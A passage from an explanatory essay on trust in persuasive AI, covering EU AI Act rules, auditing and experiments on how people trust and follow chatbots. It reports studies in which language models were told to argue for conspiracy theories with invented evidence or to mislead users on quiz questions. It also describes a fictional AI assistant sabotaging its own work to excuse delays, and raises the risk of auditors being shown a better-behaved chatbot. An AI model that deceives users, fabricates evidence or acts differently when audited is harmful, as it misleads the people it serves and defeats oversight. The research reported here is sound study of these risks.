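| Consent | 5.2 | 5.1 | 57.9% |
| Autonomy | 5.2 | 5.0 | 62.6% |
| Privacy and security | 5.1 | 5.0 | 56.6% |

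Rahman and Adaji write that transparency significantly enhances trust, but they report no significance tests. Individual ratings typically varied by more than a point, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 is small. People clearly favoured the open version when they had to choose, yet most gave fairly high ratings to an app whose terms they could not decline.

The study measures only perceived trust. Participants judged screen designs, and a dishonest company could easily copy the data-protection icon. The open version also rewarded users with in-app currency for reading about data rules, which is itself a persuasive technique. A more informative study would give people a mixture of honest and biased systems and test whether openness helps them tell the two apart. If an explanation reveals a real fault, their trust should fall.

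### What EU law requires

In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission describes the EU's AI Act as the first legal framework for AI. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

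The Act mentions effects as well as aims, so regulators do not always have to prove that anyone intended to distort people's behaviour. The words "purposefully manipulative" may still let companies dispute intention. The requirement of significant harm also excludes much everyday influence. The insurer's app might cause serious harm by delaying treatment, but if it only recommends exercises in plain language, a regulator could struggle to show that it used a manipulative technique.

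Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, but the law firm COBALT confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

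The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5 in response to AI-generated sexual images, but these have little to do with persuasion. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Under these rules, the baker is entitled to know that she is talking to a machine, but the campaign doesn't have to tell her that it has fixed the chatbot's aim or that the chatbot uses her objections to select its arguments. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's principle would require both disclosures, unless the campaign could claim the exception. If the tax went to a referendum, the chatbot would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts systems intended to influence voting in that category. The stricter duties for such systems start only on 2 December 2027, and providers will usually assess their own compliance.

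### What auditors could find out

An outside auditor could run checks that the patients and the baker cannot. An auditor with access to the insurer's payment rules could pick out the cases in which good treatment costs the insurer money and score them separately. The auditor could also give the app the same imaginary patient twice, changing only who pays for the physiotherapist. If the advice also changed, money would be influencing it, whatever the developer intended.

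An auditor could read the instructions the campaign gave its chatbot and compare the chatbot's conversations with different people. Suppose it tells the baker that the tax will hardly affect small businesses, and tells a trade unionist that business owners will finally pay their share. Each message might sound reasonable to the person who receives it, and only someone who saw both would notice the problem. Tools that help users check individual claims would not reveal it.

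Auditors would need independence and access. Developers may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Volkswagen, whose emissions scandal Manzini and colleagues mention, fitted cars with software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. A deployer could similarly give auditors a better-behaved chatbot than the public uses, so auditors should also examine a sample of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy.

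Responsibility can be hard to trace as well. One company may supply the underlying AI model, another may turn it into an exercise app, and the insurer may set the rules about costs. An audit of the model alone could miss problems introduced by the other two companies. Audit results also go out of date quickly because a deployer can change a chatbot's instructions in minutes. A certificate issued in March may not describe the system the baker talks to in April.

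## Do users hold machines to moral expectations?

An audit can show how the campaign's chatbot treats people, but whether the baker feels let down when it misleads her depends on what she expected of it. Philosophers have mostly described such expectations by thinking about their own cars, ropes and calendars, while psychologists have tried to measure them in experiments. The experiments cover several reactions, some of which are much better evidence than others that people expect from machines what they expect from each other.

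Suppose a driver thanks her navigation app when she arrives and rates it as honest in a survey. She also blames it when it makes her miss a flight, and feels betrayed when she learns that restaurants pay to have drivers sent past them. She might thank the app without thinking that it owes her anything, and her rating only describes what she thinks the app is like. Blame and betrayal are better evidence of moral expectations, because both usually imply that something happened that shouldn't have. But she might blame the app only as the cause, as she would blame fog for a delay, and she might feel betrayed by the company. To show that she holds the app itself to a moral standard, we need a reaction that is directed at the app and treats its failure as a moral wrong as well as a fault.

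### Politeness to a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people follow a familiar social rule with computers. Under this rule, if an author phones you to ask how you liked her book, you will probably say something kind, but you may be franker when somebody else asks.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes and repeats the 1994 experiment behind this claim. The original researchers recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and showed every student the same score of eight correct answers, along with praise for its own teaching. Ten students then assessed the computer on the machine they had just used, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper.

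Students who answered on the same machine gave it a higher average score (5.6) than those who answered on the other machine (4.5), and their answers varied less. Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, note that people also give kinder and more uniform answers when human interviewers ask about themselves. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I", so the effect did not seem to depend on humanlike design. Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond socially to machines automatically, because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially.

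Heyselaar followed the original script with 132 participants in the Netherlands, whose average age was about 23. The average score was 5.7 on both machines, and the answers varied about equally. Heyselaar suggests the effect may depend on novelty. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, so a computer that commented on their work was unusual.

Another possible explanation, which Heyselaar also mentions, is that participants today assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so are polite on both. This would fit the results, because the score on the same machine hardly changed between the two experiments while the score on the other machine rose to match it. But the results would look the same if the Dutch students simply liked the tutor more.

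A 2025 preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found the effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but not among people aged 18 to 29. It attributes the difference to familiarity. A 2026 paper, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. If novelty is the main cause, these social responses may not last.

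People who treat computers socially don't necessarily treat them as equals. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human than a computer interviewer.

Much of this evidence about politeness matters less to the question of trust than it seems to. People are polite to strangers they don't trust, and someone who says "thank you" to a cash machine may be following a habit. The failed replication is also weak evidence that people don't hold machines to moral expectations, because a person can be rude to a vending machine and still think it ought to give change.

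### What "sincere" means on a questionnaire

Researchers can ask people more directly what they think of a machine with questionnaires. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed one that separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that moral trust in this sense depends on whether people judge the system to be ethical (it follows moral norms and aims to do good) and sincere (it is genuine and authentic).

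Nickel and Spahn use "sincere" differently, to refer to the values a system promotes. A system can seem genuine and still fail their requirement. Elisa might rate her calorie-counting app as sincere because its praise sounds heartfelt, even though it encourages her to eat less when she needs to eat more.

Separating the two kinds of trust is useful because many questionnaires mix them. Everett and colleagues mention a widely used scale that includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". If one person rates an assistant 7 for reliability and 1 for integrity, and another does the reverse, both have an average score of 4, although the first thinks the assistant works well for somebody else's benefit and the second thinks it means well but keeps failing.

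The wording of the questions is also a problem. Moral words can have nonmoral meanings, as when an engineer says that a bridge has integrity and means only that it is structurally sound. People asked to rate how "sincere" a chatbot is may also pick a number only because the form requires one. Malle and Ullman reduced this problem by letting people answer that a word does not fit the machine, and those answers may be as informative as the ratings.

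Everett and colleagues report a preprint in which people found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This shows that talk of trusting an AI makes sense to people, but not what they mean by it. On Nickel's entitlement account, we would also expect people to find it more natural to speak of trusting an alarm clock than the moon, because an alarm clock is supposed to do something for its user and the moon isn't supposed to do anything for anyone.

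Another preprint in their review compared 20 AI systems and found that performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, but a weaker one for autonomous killer drones. People seem to take morality into account, but when they judge a drone they may well be thinking of the army that sends it. Everett and colleagues stress that moral trust is a psychological inference and does not require the AI to be a moral agent.

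### Sending money to a robot

Economists often measure trust with a game. One player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. Eric Schniter, Timothy Shields and Daniel Sznycer (2020) compared games between people with games in which the second player was a robot, programmed to return money as people had in earlier games. People invested similar amounts in humans and robots, but their social emotions afterwards differed.

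This result shows why behaviour alone cannot settle whether users hold machines to moral expectations. The robot offered roughly the same prospects as a person, so someone who cared only about the likely return had reason to invest the same amount in either. Participants therefore relied on both to a similar degree, but differed in the feelings that come with being treated well or badly by someone.

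In other games, people do behave differently towards machines and humans. *One size fits all?*, a 2026 paper, cites one game in which people trusted and cooperated differently with robots than with humans, and another in which they cooperated more with humans. In its own experiment, which used a task that measures consideration for others, participants treated robots less considerately than they treated people, even after the researchers adapted the task. Everett and colleagues add that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do. If it has no use for the money, it is hardly resisting temptation when it doesn't keep it.

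### A robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. It greeted them, offered to shake hands and talked about bonsai trees. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt, in which they could win $20 by finding seven items in two minutes. To give the students a real grievance against the robot, the researchers made the game easy enough for everybody to succeed, then had Robovie tell each student that they had found only five items and would not get the prize.

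In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65%) held Robovie at least partly accountable. They held it less accountable than they would a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), some participants accused the robot of lying or cheating.

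Those accusations are probably the best evidence so far that people apply interpersonal standards to machines. The students accused the robot itself of lying, which is a moral failure. A kettle that doesn't heat has let its owner down in Nickel's sense, but few people would call it a liar. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that the researchers proposed a new category for social robots, between machines and humans.

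But the set-up may have encouraged this reaction. According to the *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), someone in another location controlled Robovie's speech and movements. The script for the dispute had the robot claim responsibility and assert its authority, so students who blamed it were partly accepting what it had said about itself. Interviewers also asked whether Robovie could think, feel happy or be a friend, which may have led students to discuss it in personal terms.

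The comparison with the vending machine has a weakness too. Students argued with Robovie in person but only imagined the vending machine, which caused a different kind of loss and presumably didn't argue back. A screen that displayed the same false score in the same words would have been a better comparison. If people blamed the screen just as much, Robovie's humanlike body would not explain the result.

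Later studies of blame have had mixed results. In one experiment that Manoli and colleagues describe, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, they blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation. In another, 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. Other studies found that people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. How much people blame a machine seems to depend on the kind of accident and on who else they can blame.

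### When one AI's misconduct counts against others

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether people who read about one AI behaving badly think worse of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. People who read the immoral version expected worse behaviour from the assistant and from similar assistants, whether human or AI.

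In a further experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about humans or AIs in general. The human Ezal's misconduct no longer affected judgments of humans, but the AI Ezal's misconduct still affected judgments of AIs. They call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group of outsiders.

The result matters to deployers, since one dishonest chatbot could damage the reputation of an honest one. But it is only indirect evidence about moral expectations, because the questionnaire measured predictions about whether the assistant would do various good and bad things, such as breaking the law against orders. Readers may also have had a sensible reason to generalise, since two chatbots from different companies can run on the same underlying model, whereas two people called Ezal share nothing comparable.

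The story also told readers that the AI acted deliberately and wanted an excuse. In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*) found that describing an AI as able to feel made people attribute more of a mind to it and give more weight to its interests. Describing it as autonomous had smaller effects on both, but made AI seem more threatening. People who read about a scheming chatbot may therefore judge it differently from the chatbot they use at work, whose motives nobody has described to them.

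### Betrayal by a safety device

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) studied betrayal by products that nobody mistakes for people. In five studies, they found that people reacted more strongly to harm caused by something meant to prevent it than to the same harm from a source with no duty or promise to protect.

The effect was strong enough to make people accept greater danger. In one choice, a car's air bag left drivers with a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. An alternative reduced this to 1%, but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. The total risks were:

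2% against 1% + 0.01% = 1.01%

Most people preferred the option that was almost twice as dangerous. When an equal risk of another kind replaced the risk from the device, most chose the safer option. People made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines.

This is hard to explain as habit, because people were choosing between products they had never used. It also shows that people can react strongly to betrayal without thinking the device has a mind. An air bag is supposed to protect the driver, and one that kills the driver does the opposite. But the study doesn't show whether people felt betrayed by the air bag or by its manufacturer. Some may simply have found death by air bag more horrible to imagine.

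A persuasive app that promises to improve someone's health can fail in a similar way. If Elisa discovered her app had made her illness worse, she might be angrier than if it had done nothing, even though she never thought the app cared about her.

### Disloyal machines and dishonest firms

Chatbots can describe their own conduct, so people have more opportunity to see them as disloyal. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about invented conversations with an AI. In one, the AI revealed that it was using a person's entire chat history to improve itself and increase profits. Banks designed the scenario as a betrayal, but no participant described it as a matter of loyalty. Six thought the behaviour was bad, six thought it was good, and 15 had mixed feelings. Those who objected mostly worried about consent and how the data would be used, while some thought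 the user should have known better.

The participants did object to bad behaviour. Twenty condemned an AI that repeatedly won a suspicious coin-toss game, and their complaints included trickery and cheating. In another conversation, an AI planning a holiday in Hawaii invented a hotel inside a volcano and flying dogs that bring gifts. Only 15 people called this bad, and they described it as an error much more often than as a lie.

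Across the scenarios, participants often complained that the AI had not done what the user asked. They also often blamed the people involved. Some said the user had written a poor prompt or should have walked away. Others blamed the programmer, including one who described the AI as looking after its own interests but attributed this to whoever had programmed it.

The study was small, conservatives were underrepresented, and one researcher analysed all the answers. The participants were also judging an imaginary user's experience. Someone who had confided in a companion chatbot for two years might take the same revelation much more personally.

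In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) directly measured how betrayed people felt, though by a company rather than a machine. They asked 401 people in the United States to imagine buying health insurance from a firm that claimed either to use AI or not to. In the scenario, the buyer later fell ill, received less money than expected, and learned whether the firm had used AI to calculate the payment. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how cheated, betrayed and lied to they felt, and whether the insurer had meant to take advantage of them or abuse them.

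| What the insurer said | What it did | Average betrayal score |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | It used AI | 5.06 |
| It used AI | It did not use AI | 5.20 |
| It did not use AI | It used AI | 5.51 |
| It did not use AI | It did not use AI | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare insurers that made the same claim about using AI. Among those that denied using it, the dishonest one scored 1.14 points higher than the honest one. Among those that claimed to use it, the difference was 0.14 points and not statistically significant. They conclude that hiding the use of AI makes people feel betrayed, while falsely claiming to use it does not.

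These comparisons combine the effect of lying with the effect of letting AI calculate the payment. We can separate the two by comparing honest and dishonest insurers that calculated payments the same way. Hiding the use of AI added 0.45 points among insurers that used it, and falsely claiming to use AI added 0.83 among those that did not. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences, but they suggest that overstating AI use may not be harmless and that people partly dislike having AI decide what they receive.

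Even the insurer that avoided AI and told the truth scored above the midpoint of the betrayal scale. All the participants had read that the insurer paid less than expected, so some of the betrayal they reported may have been disappointment with the payment. The experiment shows that concealment can make people feel betrayed by a firm, but the questions named only the insurer as the possible culprit, so participants could not say that the AI had betrayed them.

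### Expectations that depend on a role

People expect different things from a friend, a teacher and a shop assistant, so asking whether they have moral expectations of machines in general may be too simple. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that the standards for a chatbot depend on the role it plays. They distinguish relationships by how much each involves care, transaction, hierarchy and mating.

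In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot declines to discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. The same reply might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor but would seem badly wrong in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

Earp and colleagues offer a theoretical framework, so their paper doesn't show that users judge chatbots this way. Some of Banks's interviews suggest they do. When an AI insulted someone who had asked for encouragement, some participants doubted that this was a moral issue, because they thought people shouldn't use an AI as a therapist. When another AI locked a worker out of leisure activities until a deadline, some said their judgment depended on whether the user or an employer had asked for such supervision.

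Roles matter especially for persuasion because the deployer usually chooses them. Most people expect a shop's chatbot to recommend the shop's products. If a companion chatbot recommends the same products to a lonely user, the user may take the advice as a sign of care when it is part of a sale. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered", because the company behind the chatbot shapes the interaction between the chatbot and the user. A deployer that presents a sales system as a friend invites expectations it may not intend to meet.

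### What the four views can claim

Those who think that only people and organisations can be trusted can point to the anger at the insurer and to the participants who blamed programmers. They can also accept that students called Robovie a liar, because Holton's claim was about which reactions are justified, and students can be wrong about a robot just as they can about a person. But those who hold this view can't easily say that people always direct their anger at the makers, since most of the students held Robovie partly accountable even though they knew it was a machine.

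The best support for the view that technology can be trusted without having a mind comes from the air bag evidence and the frequent complaint in Banks's interviews that the AI hadn't done its job. Both fit Nickel's idea that people feel entitled to have things do what they are supposed to do. Nguyen's account is harder to assess from these studies because none of them measured whether people had stopped questioning the machine before it failed.

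Followers of Baier can use the insurance experiment, since it examined how people reacted when they learned what a company had been doing. But several participants in Banks's interviews were not surprised that an AI exploited its user's data, and thought the user should have expected it. This is a problem for the followers' test, because people who already expect exploitation have little trust to lose, so their calm reaction doesn't show that the relationship is good.

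The accusations of lying and the importance of roles give Nickel and Spahn some support, but none of these experiments tested their central claim that users expect a persuasive system to respect their values. Researchers could test it with the fuel-saving assistant by asking drivers beforehand how much punctuality matters to them, then varying whether the assistant saves fuel and whether it takes account of that preference. Afterwards they could ask drivers whether the assistant, the manufacturer or nobody had wronged them. If drivers said the assistant had wronged them even when it saved all the fuel its maker had promised, they would be expecting more from it than good performance.

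## Does trust decide who is persuaded?

Drivers who feel wronged by a fuel-saving assistant may stop trusting it but still change how they drive because of it. The usual advice not to trust a doubtful source protects people from persuasive systems only if a system needs their trust to influence them and they mostly trust systems that deserve it. If both are true, the baker who distrusts the campaign's chatbot is fairly safe from it. But if the chatbot can change her mind while she distrusts it, her suspicion won't help much. And if a dishonest chatbot can win as much trust as an honest one, it can mislead even people who listen only to systems they trust.

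Researchers have recently tested both possibilities with AI systems that argue or give advice. They usually measure trust by asking people for ratings, and influence by recording whether people change a belief, an answer or a sum of money. People's trust ratings often don't match how much the system influences them.

### A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the researchers also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They also rated their agreement with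 the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by a similar amount, 12.1 points, when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

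The misleading arguments did not make people trust AI less. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points among people who heard the case for their theory and by 0.37 points among those who heard the case against it. The misled group also found the arguments stronger and the AI more collaborative, and both groups considered it about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading arguments supported their views while the other arguments challenged them. The difference in trust was small, and an analysis that pools all four experiments slightly favours the model that argued against the theories, so it seems safest not to conclude that lying increased trust.

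People who trusted AI more before the conversation changed their minds more, whichever side the model took, but distrust protected people only weakly. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate how far the AI could move each participant, and attitudes to AI were among the strongest predictors. Even among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, the two kinds of conversation left beliefs an estimated 17.5 points apart, compared with 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest to move. Frequent users of AI were harder to move, perhaps because they had seen it make more mistakes.

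### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

After giving their ratings, the misled participants read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the study. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%.

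This is good news about false beliefs, but it also suggests that distrust has limited effects. Many participants accepted corrections from an AI just after learning that another AI had misled them. The notice alone probably caused part of the fall. Costello and colleagues measured belief again after the correction but not trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's trust survived learning what the AI had done, which is Baier's test. Outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction within minutes of hearing a lie.

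In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. The share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began to present the facts.

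The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied, and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

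Users cannot see any of this in the conversation. A single instruction about accuracy reduced GPT-4o's ability to mislead by more than half, but only the deployer knows whether a chatbot has received such an instruction.

### An assistant that is always wrong

People often use the same assistant for months, so they might learn from experience how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments, with 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. People first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked when it would be half as big as on day ten. (The answer is day nine.)

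Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

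| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had been right half the time | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that participants had been unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In the third, it was the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and it still persuaded many participants to switch.

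With feedback, people followed an assistant less when it had a bad record. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how often people followed it. Jones and colleagues often describe following the advice as "trust", though it is closer to what philosophers call reliance. Participants in the second experiment did notice that the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes. In separate ratings collected at the end, they put the frequency of its errors at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. Yet they had adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer to the fifth question just as often.

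Participants who did get feedback could tell that an assistant was unreliable, but not why. The researchers had told the always-wrong assistant to mislead participants, yet those who used it rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The distinction matters because a user might forgive a shopping assistant's mistake about a product but would want to stop using one that lies for a sponsor.

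Knowledge seems to protect people better than suspicion does. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people with a correct answer would abandon it 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Even 60% is high, and people usually consult an assistant about things they don't know.

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of a language model. The model got people to accept its answer in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%, and participants also rated the model as more reliable. Trust and influence went together here, but the model also wrote messages about four times as long and used far more mathematics, so better-looking arguments might explain both results. The model had an advantage from the first disagreement, before either adviser had a record. People generally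 seemed to start with high trust in the model and lower it only when feedback gave them a reason.

### Trusting an adviser without giving more

High trust doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery with a real £97 prize and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group received no advice. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

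Participants rated the AI nearly one standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisers. They also found it more rational and its advice more convincing. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study could have missed a difference of a few pounds, but there was no sign that the more trusted adviser had more influence.

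This doesn't show that trust is irrelevant, because nobody had asked the advisers to push for anything. When they suggested a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so participants who followed their adviser's suggestion exactly would have given similar amounts in either case. The AI had apparently adapted to the people it was talking to, since the same model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it directly how it would divide the money. The AI adviser also endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and an adviser that mostly agrees with people gives them little reason to change their plans.

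### Preferring a person and following a machine

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments that tested whether people's preference for human or AI advice affects whose advice they follow. The 716 participants played an investment game and were paid according to their results. They first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In each of 26 or 32 rounds, they chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice.

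Musso measured influence by how far people moved from their own first choice towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves toward a recommendation, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it completely). If someone first invests £100, hears a recommendation of £200 and settles on £143, they have moved £43 of the £100 difference. Their weight of advice is 0.43, which was the average in the first experiment.

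Participants slightly preferred human advisers, with an average rating of about 57 in the first experiment, but they gave AI advice as much weight as human advice. Only people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference for an adviser did. This makes sense because someone can prefer a human and still think an AI's advice is worth taking.

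*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, again with real money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about what the AI could do, which went away when people saw its recommendations.

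In the same study, the AI's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Jones and colleagues used quiz questions with one right answer, so each result was good evidence about the assistant. But a sound investment can easily lose money in its first month, so someone who judges advisers by such results may trust one who was just lucky.

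### Why people argue less with a machine

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes research with S. Jung on what people do when an AI disagrees with them. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade everyone to take the opposite view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

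In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't hold a real opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to persuade it, and that they became more open to the opposing view because they weren't defending their own.

People who don't argue with a machine because they think it won't change its position are often right. The campaign's chatbot will keep supporting the tax whatever the baker says. But arguing also lets her test her own objections, and she loses that benefit if she stays silent. This is a problem for Nickel and Spahn's proposal that users should be able to answer a persuasive system. Giving people a way to answer does little good if they don't think it worth using, so a designer might have to show users that their objections can have an effect.

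Jones and colleagues found some contrary evidence. In their fourth experiment, about half of the people with human advisers wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, but this made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded. The two studies are hard to compare because Tomaino's participants were told whom they were talking to, while Jones's formed their own impressions. The topics also differed. People may defend an opinion about exercise out of pride, but they have less reason to resist being corrected on a physics question.

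People's reluctance to argue with an AI could make it more persuasive even if they don't trust it more, at least as questionnaires measure trust. This reluctance is closer to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. But these participants stopped arguing because they thought it was pointless, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves.

### Friendly language

Companies often make their chatbots sound friendly, and the evidence on whether this increases trust is mixed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more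 effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this style weakens the usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In this scenario, a group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

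All four versions of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm version praised people's questions and added emojis, while the contextualised version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and the plain version did neither. Participants noticed the differences, but neither warmth nor contextualisation raised their trust. Used alone, each made the assistant less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less than it did with the plain version. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

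Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, or distracted people from the assistant's arguments. Participants also rated even the plain assistant's warmth above the middle of the scale, so the styles that Liao and Sundar compared may have been further apart. Liao and Sundar also asked whether particular information was believable, whereas the trust questions in the flood study were about the assistant.

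People's decisions hardly depended on which version of the assistant they talked to. Between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it then approved it. The study had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer just by thinking again.

Participants who trusted the assistant's competence more also lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. Those with more emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable people feel relying on something, lost less confidence in the experts. Combining the two kinds of trust in one score could have hidden both relationships. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to do what it argued for. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the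 final decision, so some participants may have rated the assistant as competent because it had just convinced them.

### Checking what a chatbot says

Liao and Sundar also tested whether tools for checking information would make people more sceptical. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. One of these groups had to press it before continuing, while the other could choose whether to press it. A fourth group had no checking tool.

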